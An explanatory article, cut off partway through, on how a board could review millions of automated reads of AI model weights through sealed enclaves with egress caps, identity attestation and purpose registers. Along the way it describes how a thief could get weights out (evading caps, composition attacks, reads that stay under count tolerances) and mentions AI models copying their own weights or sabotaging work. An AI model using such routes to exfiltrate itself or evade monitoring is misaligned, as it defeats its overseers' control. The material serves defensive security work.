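# How a Board Can Review Millions of Automated Accesses to AI Model Weights

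## What reads model weights, and why the log is too long to read

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Llama 3 405B, the language model described in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Training a model of that size takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months of work, but using a stolen copy takes very little. A report on securing model weights by the American research organisation RAND (2024) lists only two other things a thief needs: the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

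A careful company logs every access to its weights. But the machines that train and serve a model have to read the weights to do their work, and they do so millions of times. A director who asked for the log would receive millions of lines, nearly all about programs doing what their owners set them up to do. People have proposed several competing alternatives for a board to review, and judging any of them requires some idea of where those lines come from.

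### Checkpoints, shards and service identities

The weights change at every step of training. Training software periodically saves a copy, called a checkpoint, so that a breakdown erases hours of work rather than weeks.

A large model doesn't fit into the memory of one chip, so the software splits it across many. A shard is the part of a checkpoint that one machine or chip reads or writes. Meta used 16,384 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do the arithmetic) to train Llama 3 405B on most of its training sequences. Eight GPUs shared the work within each layer, sixteen such groups each handled a different block of layers, and 128 copies of that arrangement ran in parallel on different data (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). When the job saved a checkpoint, each GPU's shard was between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes.

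These programs run without a person operating them. They act under service identities, which are credentials assigned to programs rather than people. A program presents its credential to the storage system, which checks it and returns the data, and the access is logged. Each logged read, write, copy or decryption of weights is called an access event.

### A training job, from start to restart

A scheduler picks the machines and launches the same program on each. In a new run, the weights start as random numbers, so there is nothing to read. If the run continues from earlier work, every GPU reads its shard of the saved weights, which adds the first few thousand read events to the log.

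Each checkpoint save also adds a burst of write events to the log, because thousands of GPUs write at the same moment. Meta built a storage system of 7,500 servers for Llama 3, and checkpoint writes saturated it for short periods.

The chips in a training job wait for one another at each step, so one failed GPU may force the entire job to restart. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days, or about one every two hours and 47 minutes. Of these, 47 were planned, for things like firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions, including 148 caused by faulty GPUs.

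Most of the reading happens when a training job restarts after a crash. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes this routine for a much smaller model trained on 480 GPUs. The team replaced the failed machine with one of four spares and relaunched the job from the most recent checkpoint, which required reading that checkpoint.

At Meta, automation handled most of this, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. For anyone reviewing the log, the lack of human involvement may be a bigger problem than the volume. A reviewer can ask a person why they opened a sensitive file, but almost all of these reads happened without anyone deciding on them at the time.

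*MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of training jobs, distinguishes recoveries by how much of the job they affect. The lightest restarts only the affected processes. A heavier kind replaces a faulty pod (a group of processes that the scheduler moves as a unit) and then restarts the training processes. The heaviest, used for failures of unknown cause, reschedules every machine in the job. The type of recovery determines how many shards are logged again.

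### A serving job

Serving means running the finished model for its users. When traffic grows, fleet-management software starts a new machine, which presents its service identity, obtains a key to decrypt the weights, and loads them into memory. This creates at least two access events, a decryption and a read, and more if each GPU fetches its own shard.

Once a machine has loaded the weights, it answers users from its own memory. It runs through the weights again for every token it produces, but those passes don't touch storage, so they create no access events. The log records only loading, so nobody can learn from it what a machine did with the weights afterwards.

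Updates add more reads, because every machine in the fleet loads each new version the company releases. A fleet of 5,000 machines with eight GPUs each (an invented example) would add 40,000 reads per update.

According to RAND, a company has to protect its weights in five environments: training, research on trained models, public serving, internal use, and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. Systems in all five read the weights. Access is probably least regular in research, where patterns change as experiments start and end.

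### One line of the log

Formats differ between companies. The record below is invented, but a reviewer would want roughly these fields.

| Field | Sample entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 November 2026, 03:12:07 UTC | When storage handed over the data |
| Service identity | run07-trainer | The credential the program presented |
| Action | Read | Could also be write, copy or decrypt |
| Object | Run 07, checkpoint 412, shard 9311 | Which piece of which saved copy |
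| Size | 1.9 GB | How much data left storage |
| Machine | Node 1163, GPU 7 | Where the request came from |
| Job | Run 07, restart 288 | The launch the request belonged to |
| Key | Key 55, released | Which key decrypted the shard |
| Result | Allowed | Whether the storage system agreed |

This line would look just as harmless if an intruder had stolen the trainer's credential and sent the same request from a machine inside the cluster. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer has to check other records to see whether run 07 was restarting at 03:12, whether node 1163 belonged to it, and whether thousands of sibling reads arrived in the same minute. The record identifies the program that read the shard but has no field for a reason, so the reviewer has to infer the rest.

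### 7.6 million reads, five of them bad

Meta's figures are good enough to build an example on. Suppose every GPU rereads its shard after every interruption:

466 interruptions × 16,384 GPUs = 7,634,944 reads

At ten seconds per line, an optimistic pace given the lookups above, a reviewer would need about 21,200 hours to read the log for 54 days of one training job. That is more than ten years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

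Suppose that five of the 7.6 million reads were illegitimate, although nothing in Meta's paper suggests that any were. That would be one in about 1.5 million. A person reading the log full time gets through 720,000 lines a year, so they would need more than two years, on average, to get from one illegitimate read to the next.

The five reads in the example might have come from a stolen credential, an engineer who wanted to try something, or an AI agent that went beyond its task. One Llama 3 shard is at most 4 gigabytes, about half a percent of the model, so five single-shard reads would not give a thief a model that runs. A successful theft would require at least one of the five to be a read of an entire checkpoint.

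The 7.6 million figure is an illustration. It is too high if some recoveries restart only part of a job, or if one GPU reads a shard and passes it to others over the internal network. It is also too low because it counts only restarts. If the job had saved a checkpoint every hour (Meta's paper doesn't give the interval), the saves would have added about 21 million write events. Research and serving would add more.

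The figures also date from 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, reports 38,236 explicit failures in three months on a more recent cluster of 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Most of those failures must have led to something much smaller than a reload of all 9,600 shards. If every failure had caused a full reload, there would have been 367 million reads, but the cluster would have restarted every three and a half minutes, and it spent 97 percent of its time on useful training.

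Other jobs are far larger. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on software that keeps training going through interruptions, reports that jobs commonly use tens to hundreds of thousands of GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, even with no more interruptions than Meta had, the example job would produce 46.6 million reads, and reading the log would take about 65 years.

In practice, larger jobs would also be interrupted more often because they have more chips that can fail. *TrainMover* cites Meta's mean time to failure as 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 job on about 16,000. If every failure triggers a full reread, the small job produces about 130 reads an hour and the large one about 5,900, or 46 times the reads from 16 times the chips. These are only two data points from different clusters, but the log does seem to grow faster than the hardware, so hiring more people to read it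 will not fix the problem.

### What the log is supposed to catch

A company keeps the log to detect theft, tampering and unapproved use. Theft means that somebody takes a copy of the weights. It is the only one of the three that nobody can undo, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had leaked for good. Tampering means that somebody alters the weights so that the model behaves differently. Unapproved use means that somebody with working access runs the model for a purpose nobody agreed to, which can happen without the weights leaving the building.

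Tampering shows up among the writes, so the five bad reads in the running example can represent theft or unapproved use but not tampering. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft, copying and mimicry, and sets the integrity of the weights aside as a separate problem. But another RAND guide, on securing the AI lifecycle, describes weights as something an attacker might have "stolen or altered".

The 2024 report is still the usual standard for judging how well a company protects its weights. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, so the requirements for logs accumulate at higher levels.

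| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it adds on logging and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An access log or audit trail |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Logs of all sensitive interactions; monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Automated anomaly detection; ongoing manual monitoring of sensitive interactions |
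| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware protection for the logs; comprehensive alerts over them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No new logging duty; extreme isolation of the weights |

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in mid-2024. Its experts disagreed a good deal about what SL4 and SL5 should contain but agreed much more about the lower levels.

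The SL3 entry on manual monitoring is hard to apply to 7.6 million reads. It is workable only if a routine shard reload does not count as a "sensitive interaction", so somebody has to decide which reads are routine, and a clever intruder will try to keep to those. RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens. Limiting the number of people is a sensible thing to debate, but in the running example the log would be just as long with no authorised people, because programs do the reading.

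At SL2, RAND tells companies to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled, monitored systems, and calls this a prerequisite for many other forms of security. Reviewing the log depends on it too, because a log covers only the systems that write to it. If a researcher left a copy of a checkpoint on a forgotten server, reads of that copy would not be logged, and even a flawless review of all 7.6 million events would miss them. RAND likewise says of security in general that a less secure extra copy undoes good protection elsewhere.

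### Why this has reached the boardroom

Until recently, security teams handled all of this. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. The second is an internal team that checks that those controls work and that the problems they find get fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment. The fourth is an independent committee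 of the board of directors. The other three layers report to this committee, which must make sure that the company deals with their findings.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The arrangement is voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

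It is unclear whether these committees will oversee weight-access logs. Duball quotes a duty to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model, and Mascellino reports another, to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Both duties concern the behaviour of models and the controls on it, and neither account mentions logs of access to weights. The duty on unintended access would presumably cover an AI agent that copied its own weights, but as reported it would not cover a human engineer or a foreign intelligence service that copied them. The January standards could still cover the logs. After the December meeting, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese-language news item, noted that the "key areas" the new controls must monitor were not yet fully defined.

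The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more directly relevant to model weights. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, commits signatories to assure "the management body in its supervisory function" (the board, in most companies) or another suitable independent body that their measures against systemic risk are adequate. A signatory can do this by giving the job to its head of internal audit, whose department tests the company's controls and reports to the board, with outside assurance where appropriate.

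The Code covers weights in its appendix of security measures, where it calls them model parameters. It calls for a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and for alerts when anyone copies those weights to a device the company doesn't manage. The company should explicitly authorise only the software and people that need access, and must check those authorisations at least every six months. The appendix also lists models as possible insider threats, in case one tries to copy itself out or sabotage the work. When a signatory describes its security to regulators, it must explain how far its measures follow relevant guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report as an example.

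The appendix has no rule on who should review individual accesses or how many they should review. A signatory could keep a perfect registry and renew its authorisations on schedule without employing anyone who can find the five bad reads among 7.6 million.

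## The case for sealing the environment and reviewing only its exits

Someone who reads a shard without permission has not stolen anything until the data leave the building. A company could therefore keep its weights in a sealed environment and have the board review only what leaves it, instead of the 7.6 million reads. The environment would have very few exits, each too slow to transfer a model in any reasonable time.

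The argument depends on the size of a model's weights. A password or a file of source code is small enough to leave through almost any connection in a second. The weights of a leading model take up about a terabyte, while most of what people need from the environment (answers, charts, test results) is tiny by comparison. A company can therefore cap outgoing data at a level too low for the weights to leave but high enough for its work. The cap applies no matter who or what reads the weights, so nobody has to pick out a bad read from millions of others.

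### Weight enclaves

The most detailed design of this kind is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of what RAND's highest security level would require. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and a budget of up to a billion dollars. The draft is written for security engineers, so conclusions about what a board should read are inferences from it.

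The outer layer is an air-gapped network, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network may link several sites over encrypted lines. It contains the weight enclaves, which hold the weights and every machine that needs direct access to them, whether to train, run or fine-tune the model or to study its internals. Each enclave must fit within a single facility.

An enclave runs only programs that the company has tested, signed cryptographically and put on a list. Engineers can't write code there and try it out as they go. When an AI system devises a research experiment, the experiment runs in a confined environment elsewhere on the network, away from the weights.

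An egress limit caps how much data can leave the environment. Hardware enforces the cap, so it should hold even if an intruder has taken over the software undetected. Anything too big for the cap leaves on encrypted physical media. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian who has passed the strictest level of vetting.

To stay under the cap, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning text before its answers leave the enclave, sending summaries instead of raw results, and moving systems that need large amounts of data into the enclave. They leave the size of the cap open. It depends on the size of the model and on how long the company wants a theft to take.

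### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the number of seconds needed to send it out is 8 trillion divided by the cap in bits per second. The last column below uses the 54 days of the Llama 3 training run.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time for 1 TB to leave | Complete copies that could leave in 54 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 5,832 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 583 |
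| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 58 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 5.8 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.58 |

All 7.6 million reads in the running example went from storage to GPUs. If both are in the same enclave, none of those reads crosses the boundary. If outbound network traffic is capped at 1 megabit per second, at most 583 gigabytes could have left during the run, less than the 810 gigabytes Llama 3 405B takes up. The board would therefore know, without anyone opening the log, that a complete copy couldn't have gone out over the network.

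Nobody has found the five bad reads. But even if one of them covered an entire checkpoint, the thief would need 75 days to move the copy out of the environment.

The bandwidth cap also determines how much there is to review. At 10 gigabits per second, the weights could be stolen in 13 minutes, so reviewers would have to account for every 13-minute stretch. At 1 megabit per second, no more than 10.8 gigabytes can leave in a day, about 1 percent of a terabyte, so reviewers could cover the 54-day run by checking one total per day.

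The thief may not need all 810 gigabytes. Software that serves models often rounds each weight from two bytes to half a byte, which lowers quality somewhat, and a rounded copy of Llama 3 would take up about 203 gigabytes. At 1 megabit per second, the thief could send it out in 19 days. Preventing this for the whole run would require a cap of about a third of a megabit per second. The right cap therefore depends on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, which shrinks whenever somebody finds a better way to compress models.

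A cap also has to cover the combined traffic through all the exits. Someone who controls ten gateways, each capped at 1 megabit per second, can send data out at 10 megabits per second.

### What Anthropic has built

Anthropic introduced a milder version of these controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls that came with the release. (AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, was the company's name for the protections it required once a model might seriously help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.)

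The egress limits were "preliminary", and Anthropic expected to lower them over time until a thief could hardly get the weights out before someone noticed. In announcing the release, Anthropic described many of its other controls as established good practice and this one as more particular to model weights. It also reported that the limits had a side benefit, because to set them it first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

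The second control was two-party authorisation. An employee who needs access to weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This control applies only to employees, so a training program's 7.6 million reads don't each need approval. This helps a board by separating the short list of human accesses, each recorded with a reason and two names, from the automated ones.

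The third was a software allowlist, which lets only approved programs run on a device. Anthropic described it as protection for employees' devices, such as laptops. The allowlist in the SL5 design covers the machines that hold the weights, which is a much stricter goal.

Progress towards full isolation has been uneven. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's old safety targets, describes a project to simulate research under extreme security, including isolated networks, at very small scale. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September to work on other security improvements. After early discussions, the company was "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years.

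By October, Anthropic had built a prototype and was running workloads in it to measure how much productivity it lost. It had focused less on the physical security the environment would need. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) plans to run inference (using a trained model to produce answers) in isolated environments "in the near future".

The roadmap also promises protections at least as rigorous as those in place in February 2026. Neither the roadmap nor the 2025 report gives a figure for the egress limit, which is reasonable because the figure could help a thief. But the board receives an unredacted version of the roadmap, with some details the public version omits, so a director can ask for the number.

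Anthropic also plans to review more than exits. By January 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI systems to search them for threats from insiders and intruders.

### A page for the directors

If the Llama 3 run had taken place in an enclave with a cap of 1 megabit per second, a report to the board on the 54 days could have fit on one page. The entries here are invented.

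| Item | Entry | A question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | All checkpoints in one enclave; one finished copy at the serving site | How did the company look for copies it had forgotten? |
| Exits | One gateway; 390 GB out, 160 GB of it on day 31 | What was in the 160 GB? |
| Large transfers | One encrypted drive, sent to the serving site | Who holds the key, and where is the drive now? |
| Human accesses | 14 requests, 12 approved by a second person | What were the two refusals about? |
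| Changes to the cap | Raised to 100 megabits per second for 24 hours on day 31 | Who approved it, and who checked that it came down again? |

The last row is the worrying one. In a single day at 100 megabits per second, up to 1.08 terabytes can leave, more than the entire model. Over the other 53 days combined, at most 572 gigabytes can leave. A board that saw only an average for the period, or only a statement that a cap was in force, would miss this.

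Directors could compare the total in the exits row with the size of the model. A total of 390 gigabytes rules out a full-size copy of an 810-gigabyte model having left through the gateway, but not a rounded copy of 203 gigabytes. To rule that out, they would need somebody to have examined the data that left.

Five rows are still much easier to review than 7.6 million lines, and each one is about something a person decided or could have decided. But the page is only worth reading if the environment is actually sealed, and several ordinary parts of the business make that harder.

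### Customers need a wide exit

Thiergart and colleagues assume that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and say that a company needs other controls if it isn't. Their network has no publicly accessible systems, and they mainly intend it for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and for which a model is worth more used internally than released commercially.

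Most AI companies sell access to their models. A service answering a million people at once, at 50 tokens per second each and about 4 bytes per token, would send out 200 megabytes per second, or a terabyte of legitimate text every 83 minutes. The cap on outgoing data has to be above peak demand, so in quiet hours a thief could use the capacity that customers don't.

The company could divide the service among 100 enclaves, each with its own cap of 16 megabits per second. Copying a terabyte out of any one enclave would then take almost six days. But the company would have to guard 100 copies of the weights and report on 100 exits, and an intruder who had compromised every enclave could take a different hundredth of the model from each and finish in the same 83 minutes. That attack is harder, though less so if all the enclaves run the same software with the same flaw.

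A cap limits only the volume of output and can't distinguish an answer from a piece of the weights disguised as one, which is a reason to inspect the outputs. For a company with customers, reviewing only the exits works best for models it hasn't released. Once it serves a model to the public, a second set of copies sits behind an exit that lets out much more data, and a thief will presumably use that exit.

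### Training in several places

Large training jobs may run across several sites, which must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights at each step. Each weight has its own correction, so a full set at two bytes each is as large as the model. Unless the sites compress the gradients heavily, the connection between them needs enough bandwidth that someone could also use it to copy out the weights.

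The SL5 draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, and anything above the cap has to travel on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. They offer one speculative workaround, for a type of training called reinforcement learning, in which the sites would exchange gradients once a day on drives carried between them.

For two sites over 54 days, that would mean 108 drives, each holding a file the size of a model. The "large transfers" row would grow from one entry to 108, all routine, leaving the directors with a smaller version of their original problem. The draft leaves open whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough to replace the drives.

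### Permitted steps that add up to a leak

An allowlist checks programs one at a time, so it can miss what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which an intruder combines individually allowed operations to carry data out. In a hypothetical attack where every logged event is legitimate, one approved program might copy a block of weights into working memory, a second might convert memory to text for debugging, and a third might send the debugging text to the engineers.

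The draft finds that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this and describes two possible remedies. The chip's built-in software could check that operations run in an approved order, or the company could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of these leaks anything, alone or combined. The appendix lists the feasibility of both for ordinary workloads as an open question.

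An intruder can get around the list of approved software by combining operations it permits, but the bandwidth cap still limits whatever leaves to 1 megabit per second. This is probably the best argument for enforcing the cap in hardware, and it is also why changes to the cap deserve more of a board's attention than changes to the list.

### Harm that never crosses the boundary with the weights

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes unapproved use of Anthropic's models in 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to the models and used the models for things outside their assigned work. This access stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological weapons content.

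Nobody took any weights. A board report on copies, exits and large transfers for those weeks would have looked entirely normal.

Tampering is a similar problem because the attacker wants to get something into the enclave. The SL5 design guards against this by testing and signing all code and screening outside data for hidden attacks, but according to the draft, no current screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. To cover tampering, a board would need rows for what entered the enclave as well as what left it.

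### Other people's data centres

A company can draw a boundary most easily around a data centre it owns. Claude also runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which led to a public dispute about what Anthropic had promised.

The ASL-3 standard commits Anthropic to being "highly protected" against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. It excludes sophisticated insiders, defined as those who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, according to the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the standard (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

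A critic outside the company argued that Anthropic was breaching this policy. If an executive at one of the three hosts backed a theft, the host's own espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The team could alter the access records or send a new copy of the model to a machine it chose. The critic thought such a theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at around 6 percent. But Anthropic had made a promise in the policy about a class of attackers, and the critic saw no exception for those that owned the data centres.

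Anthropic staff gave two replies. The first was that ASL-3 protections cover every environment where the models run, including cloud providers, and that the company had made no exceptions. The second was that the May 2025 amendment excluded the scenario from the policy, because people at a host who have access count as insiders. The critic answered that hardly anyone understands "insider" that way, and that this definition would include a great many people who don't work for Anthropic.

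The staff member who gave the second reply then narrowed it. They had understood "sophisticated insider" to mean somebody with authorised access to the weights, and couldn't say why the policy referred to access to systems. They guessed that people at a host who lacked that authorisation would find the weights quite hard to extract, but weren't confident. They also said they would push for clearer wording in the next version.

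The critic seems to have had the better case on the wording, but the technical question is harder. Defenders of the cloud companies pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, hardware that gives Amazon staff no way to log in to a customer's machine, and to an outside review that found no gaps in that claim. The critic replied that attacks on hardware have a long record of success when the attacker has unlimited physical access to the machine. The SL5 draft gives this some support. It notes that commercial threat models for AI chips exclude physical attacks, and it calls for tamper protection on the chips themselves.

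A board reading only about exits would care more about who measures them than about who counts as an insider. In a host's data centre, the host runs the network and controls physical access. In its 2025 report, Anthropic requires partners to have controls equivalent to its own and lists nine kinds, including audit logging, insider threat protections and access approval. The list doesn't include egress limits, although it may not be complete. Unless the contract gives the AI company its own measurements, the "exits" row for that site will contain only what the host reports, even though the host is the thief in the critic's scenario.

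Anthropic is now building its own data centres. In October 2026 it added their physical security to its goals, as part of a programme due by July 2027.

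## The case for tying every service identity to an approved purpose

A report on exits would not have shown that contractors misused a key to Anthropic's models in 2026, because only the purpose of their access was wrong. Some security engineers and privacy researchers therefore start from the reason for an access. If every service identity has a named owner and a recorded purpose, reviewers can check the purposes, which are far fewer than the 7.6 million reads, and look for reads that fit none of them. They don't have to work out why each read happened.

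The log has no field for a reason, so the company has to record one in advance. It also has to make sure the program using an identity is the one somebody approved.

### How a program proves what it is

A password is a poor way to identify a program, because anyone who copies the password can pose as the program. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that relies instead on attestation, a check of the program and the machine it runs on. SPIRE is software that implements the standard, and SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out how it works. For the trainer in the sample log line, the steps would be roughly these:

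1. Before the run, an engineer writes a registration entry on a central server. It pairs the name run07-trainer with properties the program must have, such as the machines it runs on and the system account it runs under.
2. When a machine starts, a small helper program on it proves to the server which machine it is. The proof can be a document from the cloud provider or a private key held in a security chip.
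3. The training program starts and requests an identity from the helper, without presenting any password.
4. The helper looks up the program in the machine's operating system, which knows the account it runs under and the file it started from.
5. If these details match the registration entry, the helper gives the program a certificate signed by the server, with a matching private key. The program shows the certificate to the storage system, and the name goes into the log.

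Someone who steals the private key can still impersonate the program, according to the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an open-source software organisation. The remedy is to make keys and certificates expire quickly. The standard also allows tokens as credentials, but SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible because someone who intercepts a token can reuse it.

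Attestation is only as strict as the registration entry. If the entry requires only that a program run under the account "trainer" on a cluster machine, any program launched that way gets the credential, including one an intruder wrote.

### Checking the code too

Google closes that gap by checking where a program came from before giving it an identity. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the check as it stood in May 2024. Borg is the system that runs Google's jobs.

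Most code needs approval from at least one engineer other than its author. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and signs a certificate listing the sources it used. When somebody submits a job, Borg's controller compares the program and its settings with the policy for the identity the job wants to use. The job gets its credential only if it passes this check, even if the person submitting it has permission to do so.

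At least once a day, another process checks jobs that have already started against the current policies and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply. Staff can override the first check in an emergency, but they have to write a justification, and the system notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the identity. A board could reasonably ask for the number of overrides.

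Google makes an exception for iterative development of machine-learning code, which it says does not lend itself to human review before deployment. It uses "alternative controls" there but doesn't describe them. At AI companies, the check may therefore be weakest in research, where a reviewer would most want it.

### What counts as a purpose

Attestation and code review establish which program read a shard, but not whether there was a good reason for the read. The idea of basing access on the reason comes from work on customer privacy. In a typical privacy policy, a company promises to use an address for billing, say, but doesn't specify which employees may see it. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) describes how a database can enforce such promises.

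They arrange purposes in a tree, with general ones at the top and specific ones below. Each piece of data carries a set of allowed purposes, *A*, and a set of prohibited purposes, *F*. Each request has an access purpose, *p*. The system grants the request only if both of these hold:

- *p* is in *A* or below something in *A*.
- *p* is not in *F*, nor above or below anything in *F*.

Suppose a company's tree of purposes for using weights has three branches: training, research and serving. Training covers restarts and checkpoint evaluation. Research covers fine-tuning and interpretability, which is the study of a model's internals. Serving covers public and internal use. The checkpoints from run 07 may be used for training and for research, except fine-tuning.

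| Stated purpose | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Allowed | Falls under training |
| Interpretability | Allowed | Falls under research |
| Fine-tuning | Refused | Prohibited |
| Research | Refused | Includes fine-tuning, which is prohibited |
| Public serving | Refused | Falls under nothing allowed |

In the fourth row, research is on the allowed list, but a request that gives only "research" as its purpose fails because that could include fine-tuning. The researcher has to give a more specific purpose.

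The system also has to determine the purpose of each access. Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, consider three ways. Users can state their purpose, which requires complete trust in them. The company can register each application with a purpose, which fails for applications that do several things. Or the system can infer the purpose from context, which is hard to do accurately. They choose the first and add a check that the user's role permits the stated purpose. This stops a marketing employee from claiming a shipping purpose, but a shipping employee can still claim one to look up an ex-partner's address.

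Registering each application looks more promising for machines than it did for office software, because a training program needs only two entries, one for reading weights when it restarts and one for writing them when it saves.

### One entry in the register

A purpose register lists each service identity with its approved purposes. The entry below, for the trainer's reads, is an invented example.

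| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Service identity | run07-trainer |
| Owner | The engineer in charge of run 07, by name |
| Purpose | Restart run 07 after an interruption |
| Model | Run 07, most recent complete checkpoint |
| Permitted action | Decrypt and read, one shard per GPU per restart |
| Destination | Memory of the GPUs assigned to run 07 |
| Approver | A security manager who doesn't report to the owner |
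| Expiry | 11 December 2026, or the end of the run if that comes first |

Most of these fields rule out certain accesses. If run07-trainer read a checkpoint from run 06, wrote a shard to a disk or read anything on 12 December, the access would contradict the entry, and software could check for that. The owner field identifies someone a reviewer can question, which the log alone couldn't do.

The approver matters because a stated purpose can be false. An owner planning a theft could write an entry that makes it look routine, and the theft would then pass every later check, because each check uses that entry as its reference.

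### 466 restarts instead of 7.6 million reads

With the register in place, a reviewer can group the reads in the running example by restart, which reduces the 7.6 million lines to 466 rows under one purpose. Each row should contain 16,384 reads, one per GPU.

Checking all 466 rows at five minutes each would take about 39 hours, compared with 21,200 hours for reading the log. The reviewer can check each row against other records, since each planned interruption should have a maintenance record and each one caused by a faulty GPU should have a repair record. These records come from different people and systems than the access log does, so an intruder would have to fake several records at once. The directors could read a single line stating that all 466 restarts matched a maintenance or failure record.

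That line could be true even if the log contained five illegitimate reads. If an intruder used the trainer's identity to read one extra shard during each of five restarts, those rows would each contain 16,385 reads instead of 16,384. A reviewer who saw only "restart 288, approved purpose, matched to a failure" would have no reason to look further, because grouping shortens the log by omitting the details that distinguish the five reads from the rest.

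Counting the reads in each row would help only if the count is normally exact. When a network error makes a GPU read its shard twice, that restart also has 16,385 reads. If this happens often, the company will tolerate small differences, and an intruder can stay within the tolerance.

Stealing a whole model this way is harder. The weights change between checkpoints, so a thief would want all the shards from the same checkpoint. Each shard holds at most 4 gigabytes, so copying the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 405B would take at least 203 extra reads. If the thief made them all during one restart, the row for that restart would show 16,587 reads, 1.2 percent more than expected. A reviewer could catch that if the summary included the count and the company hadn't set its tolerance at 2 percent.

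Copying a shard from a GPU's memory after a legitimate read would create no extra access event at all.

### The hospital that explained 94 percent of its log

A hospital has tried something similar on a log of comparable size. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) studied one week of accesses to patient records at the University of Michigan Health System, about 4.5 million entries covering 12,000 users and 124,000 patients. Like the weights log, the hospital's log recorded who opened what and when, but not why.

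They looked for the reason elsewhere in the hospital's database. An explanation template is a query that connects the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why he opened her record, and the same template explains every other case in which a doctor opened the record of a patient they had an appointment with.

A few templates written by hand, covering appointments, visits, documents and repeat accesses, explained 90 percent of the log. But most accesses were repeats, in which the employee had already opened the same record. The templates for appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11 percent of employees' first accesses to a record. Appointments name the doctor but not the nurses and other staff who also need the record.

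To fill this gap, Fabbri and LeFevre used the first six days of the log to find groups of employees who tended to open the same records. One group clearly matched the cancer centre. They then counted an access as explained if the patient had an appointment with another member of the employee's group. The templates explained more than 94 percent of all accesses on the seventh day.

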